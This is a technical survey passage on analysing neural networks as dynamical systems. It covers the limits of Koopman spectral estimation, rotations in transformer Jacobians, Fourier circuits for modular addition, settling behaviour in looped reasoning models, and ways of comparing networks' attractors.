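Enlarging the dictionary doesn't always bring the computed eigenvalues closer to the true ones. *Adversarial Dynamical Systems Reveal Limits and Rules for Trustworthy Data-Driven Learning* reports that extended DMD produced many false eigenvalues for the Duffing oscillator and did not converge as the dictionary grew. Computing an error bound for each eigenvalue helps separate reliable eigenvalues from unreliable ones. In monthly records of Arctic sea ice, such bounds left 17 reliable eigenvalues, including $e^{\pi i/6}$, which turns 30° per month and corresponds to the yearly cycle.

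Better algorithms can't remove the problem entirely. Colbrook and colleagues prove that, for each of two classes of system, no algorithm converges to the right spectrum for every system in the class, even with unlimited data. The first class consists of continuous, invertible, area-preserving maps of a disk, with no known bound on how abruptly they vary. The second consists of smooth, invertible maps of an interval whose derivatives have a known bound but which need not preserve length. They also prove that no randomised algorithm can guarantee a probability of success above 50%. The proofs construct systems on which the algorithm fails, for example because it can't determine whether a transient has ended.

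An algorithm with guaranteed convergence exists for systems that preserve volume and have a known bound on their variation. If a system has only one of these properties, the calculation needs two successive limits. For instance, the researcher must collect unlimited data for a dictionary of fixed size before enlarging the dictionary, and there is no general rule for how much data each size needs. If the system has neither property, the calculation needs three limits.

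A network that settles shrinks volumes in phase space, so it lacks the first property, although the authors say they can relax this condition in many such cases. A known network's weights do bound its variation. These worst-case results concern methods meant to work on a whole class, so a method may still succeed on a particular network. *Convergent Methods for Koopman Operators on Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) proves similar limits for a different space of measurements, with a ceiling of two thirds for randomised algorithms. It assumes exact data, so sampling error does not cause these limits.

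### Chaos has no finite list of frequencies

The map $x(t+1) = 2x(t) \bmod 1$ is one of the simplest chaotic systems. Each step doubles the frequency of a cosine measurement, turning $\cos(2\pi x)$ into $\cos(4\pi x)$, then $\cos(8\pi x)$. If a dictionary contains $\cos(2\pi k x)$ for $k$ from 1 to $N$, every function in it is eventually mapped to one outside it, so extended DMD with unlimited data returns only zero eigenvalues, however large $N$ is. These zeros wrongly imply that every measurement in the dictionary vanishes within a few steps. The Koopman operator actually preserves the average size of every measurement, and its approximate eigenvalues have size 1 at every possible angle. This is a *continuous spectrum*, which *An Introductory Guide to Koopman Learning* describes as typical of chaotic systems.

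The power spectrum is no more helpful here. Successive values of $\cos(2\pi x)$ are uncorrelated for typical trajectories, so this deterministic rule produces the same flat spectrum as white noise. Moore and colleagues ran into this problem in practice with a chaotic double pendulum. Adding variables to the linear model had little effect on its prediction error, so they could not use the error to determine how many variables the system needed.

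### Are the layers of a language model rotating their state?

Eigenvalues can also describe an ordinary transformer if one treats its layers as time steps. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) studied the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They computed each layer's Jacobian for 1,000 text samples, using only the last token's state, and averaged the Jacobians across samples. About 98% of the eigenvalues of these mean Jacobians came in complex pairs. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that trained transformers route information through coupled rotational modes at every depth.

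A random matrix would have almost the same percentage of complex eigenvalues. Edelman, Kostlan and Shub (1994), in *How Many Eigenvalues of a Random Matrix Are Real?*, showed that a large $n \times n$ matrix of independent normal entries has about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ real eigenvalues on average. That is 51 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama and OLMo and 40 for Gemma's 2,560, which leaves 98.8% and 98.4% complex. The skip connection, which carries the old state past each layer, adds the identity matrix to the Jacobian. This adds 1 to every eigenvalue, so the complex ones stay complex. The 98% figure is therefore not evidence that training created rotations.

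The study includes an untrained copy of OLMo as a control, but reports no separate percentage of complex eigenvalues for it. The control's eigenvalues cluster tightly around 1 in every layer after the first, so any rotation there is very small. Training spreads the eigenvalues out and makes the Jacobians less symmetric. On a scale where 1 means that a layer's main input and output directions coincide, the average for the middle layers falls from 0.95 to 0.65. These changes in the size of the rotations and the non-normality of the layers are better evidence of learned structure than the number of complex pairs.

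Even a correct eigenvalue is less informative about a transformer than about a recurrent network. Each layer is a different map and acts only once, so an eigenvalue with an angle of 18° does not imply a 20-step cycle. Averaging can also remove rotations, since turns of 90° and −90° average to zero. Eigenvalues also don't capture much of the layers' combined effect. In Llama, the combined linear map through all the layers passes on only about seven effective dimensions out of 4,096. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed the non-normal part of each Jacobian but kept its eigenvalues, the number rose to 45.

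### Frequencies over the inputs

The evidence for rotation is much better in networks that do arithmetic, where the frequencies describe variation across input numbers. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. They computed the Fourier components of the network's weights and activity as functions of the input numbers, and found that only a few frequencies stood out.

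For such a frequency $w = 2\pi k/113$, where $k$ is a whole number, the network represents the input $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, a position on a circle. It represents $b$ in the same way and then combines them using identities such as

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

The network scores each candidate answer $c$ by summing $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ over the frequencies $w$. The correct answer scores highest because all its cosines equal 1. With a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.9985, leaving little margin for error. A wrong answer that scores well at one frequency usually scores worse at others, so using several widens the gap. The network depends on the key frequencies, since removing them damaged its performance and removing the rest did not.

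But the same Fourier components can support different algorithms. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks multiply the two circular representations as above, which they call the clock algorithm. Others add them, which amounts to taking the midpoint between two points on the circle:

$$\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}\cos wa + \cos wb\\ \sin wa + \sin wb\end{pmatrix} = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\begin{pmatrix}\cos(w(a+b)/2)\\ \sin(w(a+b)/2)\end{pmatrix}.$$

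The pizza algorithm computes modular sums from the midpoint between the positions of $a$ and $b$ on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint for 2 + 4 lies at 90°, and for 9 + 9 at 270°. Both sums equal 6 modulo 12, so the readout must treat opposite directions as the same answer. The midpoint for 0 + 6 is the center of the circle, which has no direction. The algorithm therefore gives weak scores when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite, and other frequencies have to compensate.

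The spectrum of the input representations looks similar for the clock and pizza algorithms. But when $a-b$ changes and the sum $a+b$ stays fixed, the scores vary in the pizza algorithm but not in the clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues found the clock algorithm in a transformer with standard attention and the pizza algorithm in one with constant attention.

Large language models also represent numbers with periodic components. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers below 100. They fitted each number's representation with a straight line plus circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The numbers 37 and 47 share a position on the period-10 circle but have different positions on the line. Replacing the models' internal activity with these fitted curves preserved much of their ability to add,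 which shows that the models use this information. How their layers combine the curves for the two numbers into the curve for the sum is less clear.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku using a different method. It identifies two paths, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. A feature that responds to sums ending in 5 has a period of 10 over the sum, so the two papers may partly describe the same structure. Both papers needed interventions to connect that structure to the answers.

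### Removing an oscillation from a looped reasoner

A looped model applies the same map on every pass, so the map's eigenvalues again describe its behavior over many steps. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) examined the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM) and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), two looped models that solve puzzles such as Sudoku. They asked whether a slow oscillation makes the rest of the state settle later.

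Near a fixed point that encodes the correct solution, they split the deviation into an oscillating part $u$ and a remainder $e$:

$$u_{t+1} = Su_t, \qquad e_{t+1} = Ae_t + Bu_t.$$

The matrix $B$ describes how the oscillation drives the remainder. If the oscillation's size is multiplied by $r < 1$ at each step and the remainder would shrink faster on its own, the remainder eventually shrinks at the slower rate $r$. For example, a thousandfold reduction takes 31 steps when the factor is 0.8 but 135 steps when it is 0.95. Halving the slow oscillation at the start would save only one half-life, or 13.5 steps, while removing it could save about 100.

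The slow oscillations in the two models look quite different. In FPRM, the state flips from side to side at nearly every step, with a median angle of 179.7°. In HRM, it turns by a median of 3.9° per model cycle, so a full turn takes about 92 cycles. Park and Rusch analysed only solutions whose slowest mode oscillated, so their results don't show how common such delays are.

For the intervention, they ran each model until it was close enough to the fixed point for the linear approximation to hold. They then multiplied the oscillating part by 1, ½ or 0, left the remainder unchanged, and let the original network continue. The Jacobian and the state at that moment were enough to predict the effect, without fitting anything to later steps. Halving the oscillation should halve its main effect on the remainder without changing the rate of decay, and removing it should eliminate the slow decay.

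The measured responses closely matched these predictions in both models. So did the reductions in settling time, which Park and Rusch show by plotting predicted against observed values. Removing the oscillation did not change the decoded answer in FPRM. Their comparison of median settling times, counted in evaluations of a single layer, shows how much of the delay the slow mode explains:

| Model | With the slow mode | Without it | Reduction |
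|---|---|---|---|
| FPRM | 218 | 162 | 26% |
| HRM | 768 | 672 | 13% |

This is good causal evidence that the oscillation delays settling, although most of the settling time remains even without the oscillation. It provides little evidence about how the models solve a Sudoku, because the intervention happens when the state is already near the solution.

In a separate experiment on FPRM, Park and Rusch intervened earlier. They estimated the alternating direction from the model's recent steps and halved the movement along it at every later step. When they started this before the decoded answer had stabilised, accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 13.1) and the answer took longer to stabilise. When they started after the answer had stabilised, accuracy did not change. Removing a similar amount of movement along a non-oscillating direction before the answer had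 stabilised lowered accuracy by 1.1 points (interval 0 to 2.8).

The early oscillation therefore seems to help solve the puzzle, but the two intervals overlap, and we can't tell from the experiment how it helps. The early alternating direction may also differ from the mode that later delays settling, because the researchers estimated the direction from recent movement rather than from the Jacobian at the solution.

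Their own model, the Quotient Recurrent Reasoner (QRR), avoids the need to choose which oscillations to remove. It represents each token, here a cell of the puzzle, with complex numbers that can rotate together without affecting the answer. The model stops when the only remaining change is this rotation. On difficult Sudokus, it stopped after a median of 27 steps, compared with 122 for FPRM, and 0.1% of the answers it stopped on were wrong, compared with 8.9% for FPRM. It did not stop within the step limit on 2% of the puzzles.

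QRR also adds momentum to the updates. Without momentum, it still stopped after a median of 28 steps, but its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 87.8%. A version that allowed only one rotation shared by all tokens solved 91.3% of the puzzles but never met the stopping criterion. Park and Rusch attribute this failure to stop to tokens that kept rotating separately after the answer had settled.

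## What has this analysis found in modern models that iterate?

Researchers studying looped language models have mostly run the loop far longer than usual and checked whether the state stops changing, rather than using Sussillo and Barak's search. Running the loop longer finds only the stable fixed points that the chosen inputs lead to.

### A fixed point for every layer

Blayney and colleagues ran four looped models for 128 loops on 256 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The distance to the final state shrank quickly in Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted into a looped model, but Ouro kept drifting.

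Each loop contains several layers, so where the state "is" depends on which layer one looks at. Suppose the loop has two layers, $B_1$ and $B_2$, and a full pass leaves the state $X$ unchanged:

$$B_2(B_1(X)) = X.$$

Let $Y = B_1(X)$. Applying $B_1$ to both sides of $B_2(B_1(X)) = X$ gives $B_1(B_2(Y)) = Y$, so $Y is a fixed point of the pass that starts at the second layer. In general $X$ and $Y$ differ, and the settled model alternates between them. The converted Llama has six layers in its loop, so it cycles through six states in a fixed order and returns to the same state after each full loop.

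The attention patterns also settle. A layer's pattern depends only on the layer's fixed weights and the state that enters it. Blayney and colleagues prove that the pattern changes from one loop to the next by at most a constant times the change in that state.

In Huginn, the states of a few tokens oscillate or drift steadily instead of settling. Across the GSM8K test set, this happened to 0.02% of tokens with no system prompt and 0.14% after a long prompt describing a thoughtful assistant. With that prompt, 2.8% of the questions contained at least one such token. Padding of the same length gave only 0.05%, so length alone doesn't seem to cause the increase. Blayney and colleagues set the detection thresholds by eye and warn that the percentages depend heavily on that choice.

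### Why the loop needs its input again

The three models that settle all receive their input again in every pass, but Ouro does not. To separate the effects of architecture from those of training, Blayney and colleagues built 12-layer models with random weights and tried several placements of normalisation, the operation that rescales the state. None of the models was stable without repeated input. Repeating the input made most of them stable, but not those with Ouro's placement of normalisation. Ouro's drift may therefore come from both its lack of repeated input and its placement of normalisation.

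Part of the explanation is linear. For models that don't normalise the state between layers, one loop has the form

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Be + R(x_t, e),$$

where $e$ is the input and $R$ collects everything nonlinear. Without repeated input, $A$ is the identity matrix because of the skip connections. Repeated input enters through a matrix that also multiplies the old state. If the entries of $A$ are random with standard deviation $\sigma$, its spectral radius in a model with $D$ dimensions is about $\sigma\sqrt{D}$, which one common way of setting initial weights puts at 0.82. After training, the measured values were lower still:

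| Model | Spectral radius of $A$ |
|---|---|
| Huginn | 0.24 |
| Converted TinyLlama | 0.45 |
| Converted Llama | 0.48 |
| Converted OLMo-2 | 0.52 |

These describe $A$ alone, but the loop's stability depends on its full Jacobian, which includes the derivative of $R$. For example, the one-variable system $x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.75\tanh(2x(t))$ has $A = 0.5$, but its slope at zero is 2, so zero is unstable, and the system has two attractors, at about ±1.49. So a small spectral radius for $A$ doesn't rule out instability or multiple attractors. Huginn normalises its state at every layer, so the equation doesn't hold for it.

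A controlled experiment gives better evidence that $A$ matters. Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae in which a single number $\rho$ replaced $A$, using about 8 loops on average and at most 16. When they ran more loops than in training, prediction quality held steady at $\rho = 0.25$, but at $\rho = 1$ the state kept growing and the predictions got worse.

### Stages that repeat

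Earlier work on ordinary language models divided their depth into "stages of inference". Early layers tend to mix information between tokens, middle layers hold the representations most useful for classifying a text, and late layers refine the prediction of the next word. Blayney and colleagues looked for these stages in the loops by measuring how widely attention spreads and how well simple decoders can extract answers from the state. They found that one loop usually runs through the stages that a comparable ordinary model spreads over its whole depth. Ouro's loops resemble Llama's layers, even though Ouro was trained to loop from scratch, but Huginn's loops don't resemble the layers of any model they tried.

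The stages help explain what happens when a model runs for longer than it did in training. The converted Llama repeats the same stages however many loops it runs, while Ouro's stages change and its answers get worse after the four loops it was built for. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that after eight loops, the smaller Ouro model's accuracy on GSM8K has fallen by 20.47% from its peak. Ouro differs from the other models in many ways, so the small Parcae models are a better test of the link. Their stages also stayed constant at $\rho = 0.25$ and drifted at $\rho = 1$.

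A stage describes a kind of activity but doesn't identify what the model is computing. For example, attention can spread equally widely whether the model is adding the right numbers or the wrong ones. In Huginn, the state becomes much more useful to a simple classifier over the first ten or so loops, even though each loop goes through similar stages.

A model can also settle into a state that gives poor answers. Yang and colleagues trained one-layer looped transformers to add four-digit numbers in four loops. When normalisation did not cover the skip connections, accuracy held for some extra loops and then collapsed as the state grew. When it did cover them, the state stayed bounded but soon settled where the answers were poor.

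As a remedy for larger models, they penalise the estimated spectral radius of the loop's full Jacobian during training and also vary the number of loops. With both changes, the fall after eight loops shrank from 20.47% to 8.26%, and the peak rose by 4.01%. Varying the number of loops had already helped some of the addition models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

### A fixed point that moves at every step

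The most detailed study of this kind concerns the Continuous Thought Machine, a model that never settles, which Darlow and colleagues introduced in 2025. It classifies a photograph in 50 steps. An ordinary image network extracts features from the photograph once, at the start. At each step, 4,096 neurons receive some of these features through attention and update their activity. For thousands of pairs of neurons, the model keeps a running average of the product of their activities. It uses these averages to predict the class and to form the next attention query, which selects the features for the next step.

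The map that acts on the neurons changes at every step because the memory does. In *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, Hannagan (2026) froze the memory and the recent history of activity at 12 steps for each of 256 images, then iterated each resulting map to see whether it settled. It converged in 3,055 of the 3,072 cases. The spectral radius at the fixed points had a median of 0.15 and never exceeded 0.95. Another 3,456 runs from other starting states found no second fixed point.

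In the running model, this fixed point moves on before the state can reach it. On average the state was 41.4 units from the current fixed point but only 5.9 from the previous one. A one-variable system shows why. Let

$$x(t+1) = 0.15\,x(t) + 0.85\,m(t),$$

where the target $m$ moves by 1 at every step. After a while the state stays 0.18 behind the previous target and 1.18 behind the current one. The ratio is 0.15, close to the measured ratio of 0.14. The lag is therefore what any strongly contracting system would show when it follows a moving target. Contraction isn't something this model had to learn, either: with the trained image network but an untrained recurrent part, the median spectral radius was already 0.24.

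What moves the target is more interesting. Most of its motion is the same for every image, with the average path accounting for 77% of the squared motion per step. The attention queries are also largely generic:

| Attention queries | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The image's own | 72.3% |
| Another image's, at the same step | 67.5% |
| Held at their first value | 48.0% |
| Attention spread evenly | 14.5% |

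Swapping queries between images lowers accuracy by about 7%, so attention affects the answer. But holding the queries at their first value preserves 97% of the fixed point's motion, so that motion comes mostly from the recurrent update and the memory.

In a test with 50 classes, a linear classifier identified the image's class from the first step's fixed point 82% of the time, against 2% by chance. Using only the average of the image features gave 75%, so the image network had extracted most of the class information before the first step. Over the whole run, the shared path accounts for 66% of the variation in the fixed points, and differences between classes account for only about 10%. Less than 1% of those class differences lie in the plane that best displays the shared path, so a two-dimensional plot of the trajectories would show that path but almost nothing about what is in the image.

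The model's answer depends on the whole collection of states along its path, in any order, whereas in attractor computation the answer usually depends on where the state ends up. When Hannagan gave the memory the same states in random order, the final accuracy did not change. When he held the state still after the fourth step and let the memory keep accumulating it, the model became very confident and its accuracy fell from 73% to 28%.

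### The cascade that didn't explain the waves

The Jacobians in this model are strongly non-normal. Their largest singular value has a median of 3.2 and a maximum of 74, so some small deviations more than triple in one step before they die out. Training increased the non-normality, raising the ratio of the largest singular value to the spectral radius in the recurrent part from about 7 to about 23.

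Hannagan used a Schur decomposition to see the structure behind the amplification. This method chooses perpendicular axes that make the matrix triangular, with the eigenvalues on the diagonal and the other entries describing one-way influences between patterns of activity. These one-way entries made up 99% of the matrix's size, compared with 71% for a random matrix. Near its fixed point, the model therefore acts much like the feedforward chain in Qian and colleagues' test, where a signal grows as it passes along the chain although no stage sustains it.

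Darlow and colleagues had reported that activity sweeps across the neurons in slow waves, with no rhythm in the input to drive them. Signals travelling down the chain could have explained these waves, but then neurons near the front would peak earlier than neurons near the end, and they don't. The rank correlation between a neuron's position in the chain and the time of its peak was −0.08.

Hannagan points out that the chain changes at every step, so no single version of it could organise a wave lasting many steps. Sorting the neurons by when the moving fixed point peaks in each of them reproduces the wave, but the state follows the fixed point so closely that this was almost bound to work. Why the fixed point moves in a wave is still unknown.

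The purpose of the amplification is also unclear. Two smaller versions of the model, trained on handwritten digits and on small photographs, also have attracting fixed points, but in most cases their maps amplify nothing. Their accuracy barely changes when the attention queries are frozen or swapped. Amplification and useful queries appeared together in the large model, but this is weak evidence of a connection because there are only three models, and they also differ in size, task and design. The findings for the large model come from one trained copy on one task.

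### Models that solve for their equilibrium

If a fixed point is where the computation ends, it should help to build the model around one. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, do this with what they call Attractor Models. An ordinary transformer, the backbone, proposes a prediction $y_0$. A second, usually smaller network then refines it,

$$y_{t+1} = T(y_t, y_0),$$

and a root-finding algorithm speeds up the search for the state where $y$ stops changing. Unlike earlier deep equilibrium models, which start from zero, this design starts from a reasonable guess. Repeating the input matters here too. In a small test model, 99.7% of tokens converged when the proposal $y_0$ entered every step, and only 12.4% did when it served only as the starting point.

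The language models did well against others of similar size. The paper also reports that the version with 770 million parameters outperforms a standard transformer with 1.3 billion that trained on twice as much text, but the results are mixed:

| Model | Perplexity on held-out text | Perplexity on Lambada | Core benchmark score | Extended benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 770M | 13.08 | 22.37 | 22.42 | 14.20 |
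| Parcae, 770M | 12.49 | 19.71 | 25.07 | 15.19 |
| Attractor Model, 770M | 12.09 | 15.21 | 26.83 | 15.42 |
| Transformer, 1.3B | 11.95 | 17.26 | 25.45 | 15.90 |

Lower perplexity is better, so the smaller model is better on two of the four measures. On puzzles, a version with 27 million parameters solved 91.4% of a set of hard Sudokus and 93.1% of a set of mazes after training on about 1,000 examples of each. A version with 7 million parameters solved 54.3% and 46.7%, compared with 74.7% and 85.3% for an existing looped model of the same size.

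The design has two advantages for interpretation. The model's output is a fixed point by construction, up to a chosen tolerance, so researchers don't have to search for it. Every intermediate state lies in the same space as the output, so researchers can translate it directly into words.

In the language models, however, the path to the fixed point leaves little to interpret, because the backbone learns during training to propose a state very close to it. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad found that decoding this first proposal without any refinement works nearly as well as running the solver. Skipping the solver saves time, but the prediction then comes from the backbone, an ordinary transformer whose workings a fixed-point analysis can't explain. Their main experiments measure convergence and accuracy and do not trace how the backbone reaches its proposal.

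The analysis of the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model has a similar gap, since Park and Rusch's predictions applied only near the solution. In both cases, the explicit equilibrium makes the end of the computation easier to study, but neither study shows that it makes the steps leading to the answer easier to understand.

### Reading words from the loop

Other methods ask what a state contains. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026 for ordinary transformers, also relies on derivatives, but uses them to find out which words a state tends to promote. For a state $h_v$ at one layer and a later state $h_t$, it averages the Jacobian over many texts,

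$$J_v = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right].$$

Multiplying a state by this matrix estimates the state's typical effect later on, and the model's output weights turn that estimate into a ranking of words. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) adapted the method to loops by treating each use of a layer as a separate layer.

Researchers gave the larger Ouro model a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. In the first loop, the lens returned words such as "boots" and "footwear". In the second, it returned "Italy", which does not appear in the riddle, and it continued to do so in the last two loops. For 47 + 38, "eighty" was readable at the end of the second loop, but the full answer settled only in the fourth. A curve of distances to a fixed point does not show which words are readable in each loop.

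To test whether such words affect the answer, Wang and Reid replaced one concept with another inside the state and counted how often the answer changed to match. This worked in 38% of trials when they replaced the concept in loops two to four, but in only 21% when they replaced it in loop two alone. When the edit to loop two failed, the new answer typically ranked 7th at the end of that loop and 44th at the end of the last, while the original answer returned to first place because the later loops had worked it out again from the text. In dynamical terms, the failed edit was a perturbation that died out, even though Ouro's state never settles in the long run.

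In Huginn, by contrast, the content seems to depend on the input that the loop keeps receiving. Wang and Reid switched that input partway through from one prompt to another that differed by one word. In all 30 tests the model gave the answer to the new prompt, even when the switch came at the twelfth of sixteen loops. The old answer faded within about two loops. The fixed-point picture, in which the input determines where the state settles and the starting state is soon forgotten, predicts that the old state will be overwritten. The lens shows which content is lost and what replaces it.

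The lens can also help explain errors. When asked which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002, Ouro correctly answered the lira, but Huginn answered the euro. Words for Italy were common in Ouro's loops and became more common from loop to loop, but they hardly appeared in Huginn's. Huginn made this error even though, of the two models, only its states reliably converge.

The lens detects only content that is influencing the later state, so a concept that the model holds but isn't using looks the same as one that is absent. In Huginn, it works only when the two states are within about two loops of each other. Narrow edits can also understate a loop's importance. Removing one concept's direction from Ouro's second loop left all 42 correct answers intact, but removing ten directions left only 6 correct. Huginn and Ouro differ in training as well as in how they loop, so comparing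 them doesn't show which difference is responsible for their behaviour.

### One step or two per loop

We can know what each loop contains without knowing what operation it performs. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) studied the operation in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, using a task whose steps are easy to count. The input describes a graph in which every node points to exactly one other, and the model must name the node eight steps from a given start. They trained small looped transformers on the final answer only, then decoded a prediction after every loop.

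Suppose a walk starts at node 0 on a ring of ten nodes and the correct answer is node 8. The model's prediction could move through 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8, or through 2, 4, 6 and 8. Wu and colleagues found both routes in the same model, on different walks. In both cases, once the prediction reaches the correct node, it stays there if the loop continues. The final prediction alone would not distinguish the two routes.

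Since the weights are the same in every loop, the difference must come from the state that enters each loop. To test this, Wu and colleagues let a model run for six loops, changed its state with a trained linear map and then ran one more loop with the original weights. One map was meant to make this loop advance by one node, and another by two. The maps succeeded on 99.6% and 98.2% of unseen graphs, respectively. They act on each token separately and so cannot look up a path in the graph, which means the loop has to do it.

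The control works largely through attention. In an attention layer, the pattern determines which positions the layer draws on, and the values are the contents at those positions. When Wu and colleagues inserted the patterns from a run set to advance by two nodes into a run set to advance by one, two-step answers rose from 0.1% to 65.9%. The reverse exchange raised one-step answers from 0.5% to 78.5%.

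Another test checked whether the pattern carried an entry's location or its content. Suppose node C leads to D in one graph and to E in another. Inserting the pattern from the run on the first graph into the run on the second gave E in 77.8% of cases, so the pattern had selected the entry for C and the second graph had supplied its content. All three models in these attention tests had already shown both speeds in their predictions, so the results don't show how common this arrangement is.

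How well a map works depends on what the loop has learned. When training rewarded the model for advancing one node per loop, the one-node map worked every time and the two-node map only 13.2% of the time. After training on the final answer alone, they worked 66.5% and 50.5% of the time. The control also weakens with repetition, and by the third use in a row, the one-node map led to the right node in only 56.3% of cases.

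Similar routing appears in a real language model. Wu and colleagues lightly fine-tuned the larger Ouro model to follow a letter as it passes from person to person, and trained a linear map that let the model handle longer chains. For chains of eight transfers, the model answered 251 of 256 questions correctly with the map and none without it. When they copied only the attention patterns of 16 heads in the last loop from the run with the map into the run without it, the model answered 248 correctly.

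## Do networks that behave alike have the same attractors?

Two networks can give identical outputs without having the same attractors, as the one-bit memory and its version with the reversed weight show. Those networks were constructed rather than trained, but training could produce the same attractors every time. If it did, researchers could analyse one trained network and apply the results to every other network that performs the same task.

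### What counts as the same dynamics

The standard definition is *topological conjugacy*. Two systems with update rules $f$ and $g$ are topologically conjugate if there is a continuous relabelling $h$ of the states, with a continuous inverse, such that

$$h(f(x)) = g(h(x))$$

for every state $x$. Running the first system for one step and then relabelling the result gives the same state as relabelling first and then running the second system. The relabelling therefore carries every trajectory of one system onto a trajectory of the other. It matches fixed points with fixed points, since $f(x) = x$ implies $g(h(x)) = h(x)$, and it also matches attractors with attractors and basins with basins.

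Changing the weight of the one-bit memory from 2 to 3 moves its stable states from ±0.9575 to ±0.995, but stretching the number line unevenly matches the two systems. No relabelling can match either of them to the system with a weight of 0.5, because that system has one fixed point instead of three.

Two systems can be topologically conjugate even if they converge at different speeds. The rules $x(t+1) = 0.5x(t)$ and $x(t+1) = 0.8x(t)$ are conjugate through $h(x) = \text{sign}(x)|x|^{0.32}$, although the distance to the fixed point at 0 halves in one step under the first and in about three under the second. But conjugacy is too strict for comparing networks of different sizes, because no continuous relabelling with a continuous inverse connects a 64-dimensional phase space to a 128-dimensional one. In practice, researchers compare only part of the dynamics, such as the fixed points or the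 recorded trajectories.

### Dynamical Similarity Analysis

Many comparisons use only the shape of the recorded activity. Procrustes analysis, for example, rotates one set of recordings to fit another as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, proposed *Dynamical Similarity Analysis* (DSA), which compares estimated rules of motion instead:

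1. Record the states of both networks at regular intervals over many trials.
2. Replace each state with a list of successive states, as in delay embedding.
3. Reduce these lists to a few main coordinates and fit the matrix $A$ that best predicts the next step (a form of dynamic mode decomposition).
4. Find the rotation or reflection $C$ that makes the two networks' matrices as similar as possible. The difference that remains is the distance:

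$$d(A_x, A_y) = \min_C \left\| A_x - C A_y C^{-1} \right\|.$$

Suppose the rule fitted to one network multiplies its first coordinate by 0.9 and its second by 0.5, while the other network's rule multiplies the first by 0.5 and the second by 0.9. Swapping one network's axes makes the matrices identical, so the distance is zero.

Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 networks of 50 units on the three-bit memory. Procrustes analysis grouped the networks by architecture, whereas DSA gave distances close to zero between them. They also compared three kinds of network, which had either two stable states, a line attractor or a single stable fixed point, with inputs adjusted so that their average trajectories matched. DSA distinguished the three kinds almost perfectly. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) shows that a measure that compares whole distributions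 of noisy trajectories can also separate them.

But a DSA distance is not a test of conjugacy, because it can be nonzero for conjugate systems. For the two conjugate rules with factors 0.5 and 0.8, a one-variable fit gives a distance of 0.3. In *Beyond DSA*, Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) trace such errors to the fourth step, because relabelling states usually changes the measurements by something other than a rotation. They applied smooth relabellings to a family of one-variable maps, so that every relabelled map was conjugate to its original. As the relabelling became stronger, the correlation between the DSA distances before and after fell below 0.5.

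The opposite error is also possible. Suppose each state of a system is an endless sequence of coin tosses, and each step shifts the sequence by one place. This system has two fixed points, all heads and all tails. The same system for a three-sided die has three, so the two systems can't be conjugate. Yet a rotation in infinitely many dimensions turns one system's Koopman operator into the other's.

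Godara and colleagues propose searching only for matrices that a relabelling could produce. This worked much better in their tests, but they gave the search a family of relabellings that included the correct one. For two trained networks, nobody knows such a family in advance. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues add that DSA does not account for how inputs affect the dynamics, which is a serious omission for networks whose attractors change with their input.

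### Thousands of networks on three tasks

The best-known evidence that networks with similar behavior have the same attractors comes from Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They trained every combination of four architectures, two activation functions, three network sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights, each from 30 random seeds. This gave 2,880 networks for each of three tasks. Two of the tasks were Sussillo and Barak's three-bit memory and sine-wave generator. In the third, context-dependent integration, the network receives two noisy streams of numbers and a cue that indicates which one to add up.

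The shape of the activity varied with the design of the network. A standard similarity measure grouped networks by architecture and activation function. It could rate a trained network as more similar to an untrained one than to a trained network with a different activation function. A high score on this measure is therefore poor evidence that two networks have learned the same thing.

The fixed points varied much less. For the three-bit memory, the researchers started each network 100 times near every fixed point, recorded where it went, and turned the results into a graph. The graphs were very similar across architectures, with eight stable fixed points for the eight memories. In the sine-wave task, each frequency had one fixed point, surrounded by an unstable rotation. In the integration task, every architecture formed an approximate line attractor. The standard RNN stored the sum along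 one slow direction, while LSTMs and other gated networks spread it over many.

The comparison worked only for networks with equal numbers of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded networks that didn't have the most common number. The discarded networks made up less than 10% of the population, but they are the ones whose fixed points are certain to differ from the rest. In the integration task, the remaining networks' graphs also clustered by activation function.

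Networks with the same attractors may still not be conjugate. Sussillo and Barak's three-bit memory and the example that Maheswaranathan and colleagues show both have eight stable states. Some saddles in the first network have four unstable directions, but those in the second have one, two or three. A conjugacy preserves the number of unstable directions, so the two networks are not conjugate, and the routes between their attractors differ.

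### Tasks that leave more freedom

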